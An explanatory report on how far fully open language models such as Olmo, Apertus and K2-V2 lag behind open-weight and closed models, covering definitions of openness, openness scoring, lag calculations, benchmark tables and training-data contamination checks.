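# How far fully open AI models lag behind open-weight and closed models

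## What makes a model fully open, and how is a capability gap measured?

A large language model generates text by predicting what comes next. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. To produce the weights, a developer needs training text that now often runs to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), code to clean the text and run the training, and a long list of settings. Most developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made at intervals during training.

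Developers differ in how much of this they release. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access and keep the weights private. Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Moonshot (Kimi) have let anyone download the weights of many models but have kept the training data private. A much smaller group, largely nonprofits and universities, publishes nearly everything. Its models have tended to score lower on tests of ability, but the size of the gap, whether measured in scores or months, depends heavily on what counts as open and which models are compared.

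### What an outsider receives

Outsiders can use a **closed model** only through a chat window or a programming interface. The developer decides what happens between input and output, including any hidden instructions, filters or web search, and sometimes runs several models under one name. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders therefore can't credit a result to the model rather than to the product around it. The product also changes over time. The paper cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Nobody can rerun the GPT-3.5 half of that test, because the March and June versions are both gone. The paper still accepts closed models as evidence that a task is possible.

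An **open-weight model** is a download containing the weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, and enough code to run the model. The downloaded copy doesn't change, and its user can run it on private machines, adapt it to a narrow job, read the probability of every possible next token and inspect the numbers inside the network. Michaelov and colleagues consider this access sufficient for testing a model and comparing it with others, but only sometimes for working out the mechanisms behind its behaviour. The user still doesn't know what data the model was trained on. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls this kind of release "open distribution" in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026).

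A **fully open model** comes with its training data, training code and usually checkpoints, as well as its weights. An outsider can therefore repeat part of the training with something changed, which nobody outside Meta could do with Llama. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) retrained their own models for the last 7% and the last 21% of the run on text altered so that most pronouns were feminine, and found less gender bias on a targeted benchmark.

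Access to the training data also lets researchers check whether test questions leaked into training, which could distort any score comparison. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used the data and checkpoints of Olmo 3, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can inflate apparent progress, according to Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026).

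Knowing the data mixture without the code is also not enough to reproduce a model. Meta described the data sources for the first LLaMA but did not release its processing and training code. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM360* that models trained on an open re-creation of that mixture still did not fully match LLaMA's benchmark results, probably because some unpublished step mattered.

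There is no agreed definition of AI openness, and people routinely call open-weight releases "open source", according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that Llama does not usually qualify as open source because Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and leaves out the training code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks AI developers for detailed "data information" but does not require the data itself. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes that concession as contested and reserves "fully open source" for releases that include the data.

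The stricter reading is more useful for measuring a gap because it separates developers who release their data from those who only describe it. But it must cover every stage of training. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* lists Ai2's Tülu 3 as fully open, yet Ai2 built the original Tülu 3 models on Llama 3.1, whose training data Meta has not released.

A model's licence also affects how open it is. Bengio and colleagues place BLOOM, a 2022 model from the BigScience project, one step short of fully open because its licence restricts how people may use its weights, data and code, even though anyone can download them.

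### Who publishes everything

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had already released code and data with GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX in 2022. It went further in early 2023 with Pythia, a suite of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (another word for weights). One model of each size was trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for every model, plus a tool that reconstructs exactly which text was used at each training step. Biderman and colleagues designed Pythia for scientific research and said that state-of-the-art performance was not a core requirement, which matters when interpreting its low rankings in model comparisons.

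Other developers were disclosing less at the time. Liu and colleagues report that Meta disclosed its data mixture for LLaMA in February 2023 but not for Llama 2 in July. Mistral's first model and 01.AI's Yi, released later that year, came with neither the data mixture nor the training settings.

LLM360 started in December 2023 as a response to that trend. The company Petuum and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi ran the project with several American universities. They released two 6.7-billion-parameter models, Amber and CrystalCoder, with data, code and logs. Amber came with 360 checkpoints and its training text split into 360 chunks, and CrystalCoder came with 143 checkpoints. K2 followed with 65 billion parameters, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) presents it as the first fully open model of that size. MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models has continued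 the line with the 70-billion-parameter *K2-V2* (2025), which came with the complete training data and the full training history.

Ai2 released its first OLMo models in February 2024, along with the training data, the training and evaluation code, and measurements logged during the run (*OLMo*, 2024). It published thousands of checkpoints with OLMo 2, which comes in sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). Ai2 announced *Olmo 3* on 20 November 2025 and an update, Olmo 3.1, on 12 December.

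In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) opened up every stage of the Olmo 3 models' development, which they call the model flow. It starts with pretraining on general text, continues with shorter runs on curated text and long documents, and ends with the post-training that produces an assistant or a reasoning model. They released both the training text and the larger pools they drew it from, so that others can try a different selection. The pretraining pool alone contains about 9 trillion tokens.

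Switzerland's Apertus was released in September 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (2025) credits the Swiss AI Initiative, the technical universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre, whose Alps machine the project used. Ettinger and colleagues group Apertus with Olmo and Stanford's Marin as releases that include data from throughout the training process.

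The newest of these releases is Olmicro, a set of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 checkpoints in total. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents it as a modern successor to the approach of Pythia, the oldest.

### Openness by degrees

Real releases don't always fit neatly into three categories, so the testing company Artificial Analysis scores openness in points. Its *Openness Index Methodology* gives up to 6 points for availability (whether people can get the weights, and under what licence) and up to 12 for transparency about data and method. Assessors score data separately for pretraining and post-training and average the two scores. They then convert the total, which is out of 18, to a scale of 100.

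These are the scores in Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* in early December 2026 for an Olmo model and for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from the chipmaker Nvidia:

| Component | Maximum | Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: access and licence | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Training data: access | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training data: licence | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Method: disclosure and code | 6 | 6 | 6 |
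| Total | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| Index | 100 | 89 | 83 |

Olmo loses its two points because the licence on its data requires attribution. Apertus and K2-V2 also score 89, and no model has scored higher since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the index a year ago. Closed models such as OpenAI's o3 score 6, or one point out of 18. Nvidia's score has risen a lot since the launch, when its Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67.

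Olmo and Nemotron are one point apart only because Nvidia shares a substantial part of its training data, while Ai2 shares all of it. That difference matters a lot to anyone who wants to trace a behaviour back to its source or rule out leaked test questions, but the total score hides it. A developer who withheld all its training data could still score 12 of 18, or 67 out of 100, with full marks on everything else. The rubric also doesn't score intermediate checkpoints, which Pythia's users value above almost anything else.

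The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry is an independent, item-by-item assessment that checks the data for the base model (the model after pretraining) separately from the data for the finished assistant. It lists both as published for Olmo 3.1. Under the strict definition, Nemotron is still an open-weight model, though with unusually generous documentation. Counting it as fully open can change an estimate of how far fully open models lag.

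### Points and months

The gap is a difference in score, in points, between two models or two groups' best models on the same date. The lag converts that into time. Take a model released on date *D* with score *S*, and let *T* be the earliest date on which a model of the other kind scored at least *S*. Then

lag = *D* − *T*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that four invented models take the same 100-point test:

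| Released | Kind | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Open-weight | 400 billion | 62 |
| February 2026 | Open-weight | 30 billion | 64 |
| May 2026 | Open-weight | 800 billion | 75 |
| June 2026 | Fully open | 30 billion | 60 |

In June 2026 the best open-weight model scores 75 points and the fully open model scores 60, a gap of 15 points. An open-weight model first reached 60 in September 2025, so the lag is nine months.

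If the fully open model scored 63 points instead, the gap would shrink slightly, to 12 points, but the lag would fall by more than half, to four months. The September model would no longer match its score, so the February model would be the first to do so. Lags jump like this whenever releases are few, so a lag in months should have wider error bars than its apparent precision suggests.

The formula also fixes the lag on release day, so it doesn't count the time that passes afterwards. If no better fully open model appears by December 2026, the best one available will match an open-weight model that is by then fifteen months old.

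The gap in points between two models narrows near the top of a test, where few points remain, even if the lag in time stays the same. Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in its composite score, the Intelligence Index, from version to version, so a 2025 score on an old version does not show when a model would have reached a given level on the new one.

The gap between fully open and open-weight models is separate from the gap between open-weight and closed models. Most published estimates of how far "open" models trail compare open-weight models with closed ones. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combined 39 benchmarks, and report a lag of about a year. That figure is not the lag for fully open models such as Olmo or Apertus, because it is based on the top open-weight models.

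When measured in points on the same scale and date, the gap between fully open and open-weight models and the gap between open-weight and closed models add up to the gap between fully open and closed models. Gaps measured in months may not add up this way. In the invented example, the number of months fully open models trail closed models depends on how far behind open-weight models were when open-weight models first passed 60, in September 2025, and that may differ from how far behind they are today.

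### Same size, or best against best

In the same example, comparing only models with 30 billion parameters reduces the gap from 15 points to 4 and the lag from nine months to four. Both results are correct, but they suit different purposes. A same-size comparison suits someone with a fixed amount of hardware, or someone who wants to know how capable a model a developer can build with a given number of parameters. Comparing the best models of each kind shows how much capability a person gives up by insisting on full openness. A researcher who wants to study frontier behaviour with access to the training data needs this second comparison.

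The two can differ greatly because the leading fully open models are much smaller than the leading open-weight ones. Apertus and K2-V2, which are fully open, each have 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, forty times as many. In August 2026, Stanford HAI called it one of the two most powerful open-weight releases yet.

Models of the same size can also differ in how much training they received. Ettinger and colleagues compare their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with Alibaba's Qwen 3 at the same size, and report that they trained on roughly a sixth as many tokens. A small gap between the two could mean that their training recipe is good but the run was too short, and the scores alone are not enough to tell.

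Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, warn that developers usually pick the rival models, rescore them themselves and choose which benchmarks to report. They cite a team that re-examined seven papers on improving reasoning through reinforcement learning and found no real gains, because the papers had underreported how well the models did before the extra training. Ettinger and colleagues also chose the benchmarks on which they tested Olmo 3 and its rivals. This is ordinary practice in the field, and they published the evaluation code, so outsiders can at least rerun the tests.

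## How do fully open models compare with open-weight models of the same size?

In late 2025, the best fully open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters nearly matched Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size, about seven months after Qwen 3 came out. Fully open base models lagged by at least fourteen months. Both figures come from the fully open models' developer's own tests, and few tests since then include an open-weight model from 2026.

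### From Pythia to OLMo 2

Pythia was a research tool. According to Ai2, its largest model, with 12 billion parameters, does about as well as random guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%. Meta reported 46.9% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, released in February 2023.

LLM360 came closer with K2, a 65-billion-parameter model released in May 2024. By LLM360's own account, K2 beat the first LLaMA at that size and roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which was then ten months old. Ai2's first OLMo also beat an older Llama model. *OLMoE* (2024) gives ten-task averages of 75.6 for the July 2024 version of OLMo 7B and 69.0 for Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 was a year old by then, and Meta had replaced it with Llama 3 in April.

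Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (13 March 2025) claimed that the model was the first fully open one to outperform GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a suite of academic benchmarks. This isn't a same-size comparison, because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was already two years old. Interconnects' *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI*, written by Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMo 2 32B, also put that model ahead of the open-weight Qwen 2.5 32B after post-training. The Decoder's *OLMo 2 32B sets a new standard for true open source LLMs* was more reserved, placing it level with Google's Gemma 3 27B as a base model but behind it after post-training.

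Ai2 got the opposite result when it compared OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 again nine months later. It used a harder suite, assembled for Olmo 3, that includes competition mathematics and newer coding problems. On the suite's sixteen main benchmarks, the post-trained OLMo 2 32B averages 39, while Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B both average 54. Qwen's biggest leads, of 31 to 44 points, are on tests of chat, programming and mathematics.

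### Olmo 3 as a base model

Ai2 tested the Olmo 3 base models on OlmoBaseEval, its own suite, which groups benchmarks into five clusters. The table shows the scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for models of roughly 30 billion parameters and for two fully open models with 70 billion. The bottom row is the plain average of the five clusters.

| Cluster | Olmo 3 32B | Marin 32B | Apertus 70B | K2-V2 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
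|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released as | Fully open | Fully open | Fully open | Fully open | Open-weight | Open-weight |
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 49.3 | 39.7 | 72.9 | 64.7 | 63.2 |
| Code | 39.7 | 30.8 | 23.3 | 38.4 | 48.3 | 41.6 |
| Multiple choice, science | 74.5 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 | 82.2 | 80.2 |
| Multiple choice, other | 85.6 | 84.5 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 89.3 | 86.7 |
| Written answers and completion | 79.8 | 80.3 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 73.5 |
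| Average | 68.3 | 64.2 | 57.3 | 69.3 | 70.6 | 69.0 |

Olmo 3 scores much higher than OLMo 2 32B, which averages 62.6, and almost doubles its code score. It is also well ahead of Marin and Apertus on mathematics and code, but it still trails both open-weight models in every cluster except the last.

That one lead depends on Gemma 3's low score on CoQA, a set of questions about a passage. Gemma scores 12.4 when it has to write the answer and 95.8 when it picks the answer from a list. It can evidently answer questions about the passages, so the low score probably comes from how it formats its answers. Without CoQA, Gemma's average for written answers rises to 81.2, slightly above Olmo's 80.5.

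Qwen 3 is missing from the table because Alibaba never released the base version of its 32-billion-parameter model. It did release the base version of Qwen 3 8B, which averages 69.6 across the same clusters, against 60.5 for Olmo 3 7B. If the gap is similar at 32 billion parameters, the comparison with Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 understates how far Olmo's base model trails the best open-weight models of its size.

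### Olmo 3 as a reasoning model

After post-training the picture is better for Olmo. To produce Olmo 3.1 Think, Ai2 kept Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning going for another 21 days on 224 processors. Here are some of the scores from Ai2's post-training suite:

| Benchmark | Olmo 3 Think 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | K2-V2 70B | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 VL 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
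| Released | Nov 2025 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2025 | Apr 2025 | Oct 2025 | Mar 2025 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.3 | 70.9 | 78.8 | 22.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 76.0 | 80.1 | 79.2 | 88.3 | 96.1 | 24.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 83.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 90.2 | 84.8 | 39.0 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 47.6 | 68.1 | 46.3 or 57.7 | 37.3 | 55.1 | 31.3 |
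| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 86.4 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 90.1 | 74.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.1 | 56.7 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 45.0 |
| Average of all 16 benchmarks | 73.7 | 75.9 | – | 75.1 | 77.8 | 54.0 |

The first three models are fully open and the other three are open-weight. Gemma 3 isn't trained to reason at length, so its low scores are weak evidence about the effect of openness. K2-V2 has no average because Ai2 couldn't score it on one benchmark. Ai2's report also gives two different IFBench results for K2-V2.

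Olmo 3.1 scores higher than Qwen 3 32B on seven benchmarks and lower on nine. Some of the differences are tiny, such as 91.5 against 91.2 on a coding test. Where the gap is larger, Olmo tends to be ahead on recent competition mathematics and on following instructions, and behind on logic puzzles, programming, science and general knowledge.

Ai2's lead in instruction following may partly reflect training on tasks similar to those in the benchmarks, even if the training left out the benchmarks' own questions. Its reinforcement learning used prompts with constraints drawn from IFEval, one of the two instruction-following benchmarks, and from the training set that accompanies IFBench, the other. Qwen 3's developers may have trained for other benchmarks in a similar way, but nobody outside Alibaba can check.

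### Seven months, two months or fourteen

Alibaba released Qwen 3 at the end of April 2025. Olmo 3 Think scored slightly below it in November, and Qwen 3 32B is the earliest open-weight model in Ai2's comparison to reach Olmo's average. So

lag = 20 November 2025 − 28 April 2025 ≈ 7 months

This lag is a minimum, because Ai2 didn't include QwQ-32B in its comparison. QwQ-32B is an Alibaba reasoning model from March 2025, which Ai2 used to generate some of Olmo's training data. If it would have averaged 73.7 or more, the lag is over eight months.

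Olmo 3.1 shows how much the estimated lag can depend on one benchmark. Its average of 75.9 across sixteen benchmarks is less than a point above Qwen 3 32B's, so the first open-weight model in the comparison to match it is Qwen 3 VL, from October, and the lag drops to under two months. Without IFBench, one of the sixteen, Qwen 3 32B leads 77.6 to 76.4, and the lag returns to more than seven months. The seven-month figure is more believable because it doesn't depend on a single test that resembles Olmo 3.1's training.

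The same calculation gives a longer lag for base models. Qwen 2.5 32B came out in September 2024 and has a higher average score than Olmo 3's 68.3, so Olmo 3's base model was at least fourteen months behind when it was released. Post-training therefore closed much of the gap on the skills it targeted.

### Results since Olmo 3

Recent open-weight models with 70 billion parameters are hard to find because leading open-weight developers have largely moved to mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The "size" of these models can mean the total number of parameters, which determines how much memory the model needs, or the number active for each token, which determines how much arithmetic each token takes.

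The closest comparison in LLM360's *K2-V2-Instruct* is with GLM-4.5 Air, an open-weight model from July 2025 with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. On ten benchmarks that LLM360 ran, K2-V2 at its highest reasoning setting averages 78.6, compared with 80.7 for GLM-4.5 Air and 76.8 for Olmo 3 Think. GLM-4.5 Air outscores K2-V2 on eight of the ten. Before post-training, K2-V2 is further behind on general knowledge, scoring 75.2 on MMLU against 86.1 for Qwen 2.5 72B. MBZUAI's *K2* acknowledges this gap but says the model performs strongly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. LLM360's final base checkpoint scores 57.0 on MMLU-Pro, just under Qwen's 58.1.

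MBZUAI released K2 Think V2, a reasoning model built on K2-V2, in January 2026. AAP's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2* claims leading results against "other open-source reasoning systems", a phrase that can exclude the strongest open-weight models. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* calls the model highly competitive with others of similar size, including open-weight ones. LLM360's *K2 Think V2* reports scores of 90.4 on AIME 2025, 84.8 on HMMT 2025 (another mathematics competition) and 73.0 on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. In LLM360's earlier tests, the July 2025 version of Qwen 3 235B, which has over three times as many parameters but activates only 22 billion of them, scored 88.8, 84.2 and 80.7. Within about six months, a fully open model had caught up with a larger open-weight one on competition mathematics, but it was still nearly eight points behind on science.

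The most direct test against open-weight models from 2026 is at the small end. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, describe a fully open mixture-of-experts model from the chipmaker AMD, with 16 billion parameters in total and 2.8 billion active. They compared it with Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, both from 2026:

| Model | Kind | Base average (13 tests) | Post-trained average (12 tests) |
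|---|---|---|---|
| Instella-MoE, 2.8B active of 16B | Fully open | 76.7 | 73.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Fully open | 70.1 | 72.0 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Fully open | 70.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Open-weight | 79.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Open-weight | 54.1 | 70.5 |

Instella trails Qwen 3.5 4B by 2.8 points as a base model but leads it by 3.5 after post-training, the same pattern as Olmo 3. The post-trained Qwen still scores higher on science and general knowledge. The two models also may not have been tested under the same settings, because AMD labels Gemma as running in thinking mode but doesn't label Qwen that way. If Qwen answered without extended thinking, that accounts for part of Instella's lead on competition mathematics.

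The comparison also depends on how size is measured. Instella needs less computation per token than Qwen 3.5 4B but roughly four times as much memory. The open-weight mixture-of-experts models in AMD's comparison, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, date from 2024 and early 2025. The comparison leaves out Qwen 3 30B-A3B, which Alibaba released in April 2025 with about 3 billion active parameters.

*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) makes a more modest claim, that fully open models "still trail their open-weight peers in capabilities". The team trained the two original Apertus models further, on 4 trillion more tokens for the 8-billion-parameter version and 2 trillion for the 70-billion one, and added an optional thinking mode that raises the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. They report that the 8-billion model follows instructions better than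 every model they compared, including open-weight ones. Olmo 3.1 also leads at following instructions, which seems to be the easiest skill for a fully open developer to lead in.

Ai2's Olmicro 2.7B, from 30 November 2026, averages 56.5 on the five OlmoBaseEval clusters. SmolLM3 3B, which Hugging Face released in July 2025, averages 56.7, but it was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens and Olmicro on only 5.27 trillion. This comparison is good evidence that Olmicro's training was efficient, but it doesn't measure the gap to open-weight models, because Liu, Ranjan and colleagues class SmolLM3 as fully open too. On AMD's tests, SmolLM3's base model scores 9 points below Qwen 3.5 4B and about 2 points above Qwen 3.5 2B. Olmicro would probably score in the same range.

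A fully open model can be almost two years behind open-weight models of similar size and still be useful. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model trained on consumer graphics cards for less than $6,900 of computing, which a university laboratory can afford. The model outperforms Qwen 2 1.5B, from June 2024, and approaches Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from September 2024.

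At around 30 billion parameters, the newest model in Ai2's comparison for Olmo 3.1 is Qwen 3 VL, which beats it on 11 of 16 benchmarks. The near match with Qwen 3 32B therefore reflects the models available in 2025. Alibaba and Google have each released a new generation since, and results for small models suggest that the newer base models are further ahead of Olmo. In AMD's tests, Qwen 3.5 4B leads Olmo 3 7B by more than 9 points with little over half the parameters.

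### Developers choose the tests and the rivals

Ai2's chat models show how much the result can depend on which rival is chosen. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, which answers without a long reasoning trace, averages 64.7 on the sixteen benchmarks. That is nearly 8 points above Qwen 3 32B with thinking turned off, which averages 56.9, but nearly 8 points below the chat version of Qwen 3 VL, which is six months newer than Qwen 3. Ettinger and colleagues report both comparisons. Reporting only the first would have been accurate but misleading.

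One document about a model can also omit rivals that another lists. The technical report for *K2-V2* names OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 among the models in its experiments, but the main comparison on LLM360's download page includes neither.

Test settings also affect scores. LLM360 reports 80.2 for K2-V2 on AIME 2025, while Ai2 measured 70.3. Ai2 limited every model to about 32,000 tokens, and Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that K2-V2's developers allow it 128,000. Ai2 and AMD differ by about as much on the Olmo 3 7B base model's MMLU score, which Ai2 puts at 66.9 and AMD at 56.4. AMD gives the Gemma 4 E4B base model 48.8 on an easy science test, while the older and smaller Llama 3.2 3B gets 85.3. The Gemma score looks wrong, so Gemma's base average of 54.1 is best ignored.

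LLM360, a competitor, got similar scores to Ai2 on some benchmarks when it tested Olmo 3 Think 32B. The model scored 73.3 on AIME 2025, 59.8 on GPQA-Diamond and 88.7 on IFEval, compared with 72.5, 58.1 and 89.0 in Ai2's own tests. This supports the Olmo scores in the comparison with Qwen 3 32B, but not the Qwen scores.

A developer can also leave some tests unused until the model is finished. Walsh and colleagues did this for OLMo 2 and argued that all developers should, noting that they couldn't guarantee the same for rival models. For the Olmo 3 base models, Ai2 set aside four benchmarks. Olmo 3 32B averages 44.7 on them, level with Gemma 3 27B but 11 points below Qwen 2.5 32B. On the five clusters that guided development, it trails Qwen by only about 2 points. The written-answer problem explains part of the difference between these two gaps, since it lowered Qwen's score too, but the unseen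 tests are the fairer measure.

### Checking the training data for test questions

Open data removes some of this suspicion, because outsiders can search it for test questions. Ai2 built a search tool that samples short runs of words from each document and compares them with the benchmarks. When it finds a match, it checks the neighbouring words and removes the document if enough of them also match.

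Ettinger and colleagues applied it to the later stages of base training, because earlier research suggests that models memorise most near the end. They found complete validation or test sets inside popular public datasets, including Flan and Nemotron. They then trained two versions of the model for 100 billion tokens, one on the cleaned data and one on the original. Leaked questions raised scores noticeably on some benchmarks, such as the reading tests DROP and SQuAD, but made no difference on others. All of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked, yet the model did better on it after cleaning, apparently because the leaked copies were in a different format from the test.

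Ai2 focused its check for leaked test questions on the later stages of training and did not clean the nearly 6 trillion tokens of initial pretraining in the same way. Matching runs of words also misses paraphrased questions. Outsiders can search Olmo's data for questions the check missed, but they can't do this for Qwen or Gemma. If test questions leaked into those models' training, the open-weight scores are too high and the true gap is smaller than the tables show. Alibaba and Google could settle whether this happened by releasing their training data or letting an outside group search it.

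## How far are the best fully open models from the frontier?

Among models of any size, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months. Fully open models are further behind, but nobody publishes a regular measurement of how much further. Indirect comparisons suggest that they were at least nine to eleven months behind closed models in the winter of 2025–26. K2 Horizon, a much larger family of models, has since raised the fully open frontier, but the improvement is hard to convert into months.

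### Open-weight models against closed ones

Most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models had trailed the most capable models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in ECI score was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

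That average covers periods with very different gaps. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first open-weight model to match it, DeepSeek-V2, came about fourteen months later. Less than three months after that, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and no closed model pulled ahead until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Epoch AI counts two models as matched if the difference between their scores is not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2 qualified with 125 points against GPT-4's 126.

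In May 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at four months and the gap at 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points. This estimate covers only January to May 2026, and Epoch had changed its method. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than it. To test significance, Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. It counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

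This rule is lenient because a model that is probably the weaker of the two can still pass it. The lag rose to six months when the open-weight model had to have the higher score.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how the stricter rule works. It came out on 20 April 2026 and has an ECI of 151.6. The first closed model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, so Kimi was five months behind on its release day. By 28 May, when the study period ended, no open-weight model had a higher ECI, so the lag had grown to more than six months. The May estimate averages the daily lag, so it includes this growth, which a lag measured only on release day leaves out.

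The lag may not have actually grown between October and May. Four months is well inside the October interval, and the October average includes the summer of 2024, when there was no gap. A model's score can also shift as new benchmark results come in, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Kimi K2, from July 2025, had an ECI of 134.8 in the October data and 140.6 in the May data, while GPT-5 stayed at 150.

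Open-weight models look further behind in points than in months. Epoch AI compares an 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, but the headline lag is only four months. The generous catch-up rule explains part of this discrepancy, and the frontier's uneven pace probably explains much of the rest.

Bengio and colleagues, also using the ECI, put the lag at about a year, which is longer than any of these estimates. That is closer to the fourteen months open-weight developers took to match GPT-4 than to any lag measured in 2026.

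### Longer lags on narrower and private tests

Tests of particular skills have mostly shown longer lags than the ECI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's work on the subject, includes a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning about IKEA furniture and, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in its own cyber tests.

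All the estimates in this table compare open-weight models with closed ones:

| Published | Tester | What the tests cover | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability, 2023–2025 | 3 months | 7 points |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) | 8 points |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4–7 months | – |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | – |
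| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6–7 months | – |

AISI's range comes from a single model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June 2026. On narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. On longer exercises, in which a model must move through a simulated network, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, then seven months old. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, which suggests that the cyber lag has been shrinking.

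AISI's figure is a poor measure of how powerful the newest closed models are. In April 2026, before GLM-5.2 came out, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability yet, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 hadn't matched either model, so its lag would have been the same however large those jumps were. A model half a year behind can also still do harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

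Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI points to evidence that these models fall further behind closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions can't be downloaded. Their developers may tune more aggressively for the public tests, and leaked questions would have the same effect. But part of the difference could come from how the private tests are run. To keep their questions secret, testers may run a model on another company's servers instead of the developer's, and a faulty set-up there would lower its score.

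Closed developers also hold back some of their strongest models, so the comparison doesn't include those models. Both problems make the four-month estimate too short. Missing scores can also make the gap look too large. In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that this was probably true of the latest gap, because it didn't yet have enough results for two recent open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2.

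### The missing scores

None of these estimates is about fully open models. The Epoch AI table from May 2026 contains hundreds of entries but only one OLMo model, OLMo 2 13B from late 2024, and gives it no ECI. The table lists both OLMo 2 and Kimi K2.6 as "Open weights (unrestricted)". Its access categories describe what users may do with the weights, so they don't show whether the developer released the training data.

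INTELLECT-1 is one of the few fully open models with an ECI. Prime Intellect released this 10-billion-parameter model in November 2024 and made its training data and checkpoints public. Its ECI is 100.4, a level that Meta's LLaMA-33B had passed 21 months earlier. The best closed model at the time was 36 points ahead. These figures exaggerate how far fully open models lag, though, because Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-1 to show that computers scattered around the world could train a model together, not to produce the strongest fully open model.

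On 5 December 2026, Artificial Analysis also listed no current Intelligence Index score for the models at the top of its Openness Index, such as Olmo 3.1 and Apertus. One reason is that no company offers these models through a public API, which is how testers normally access models.

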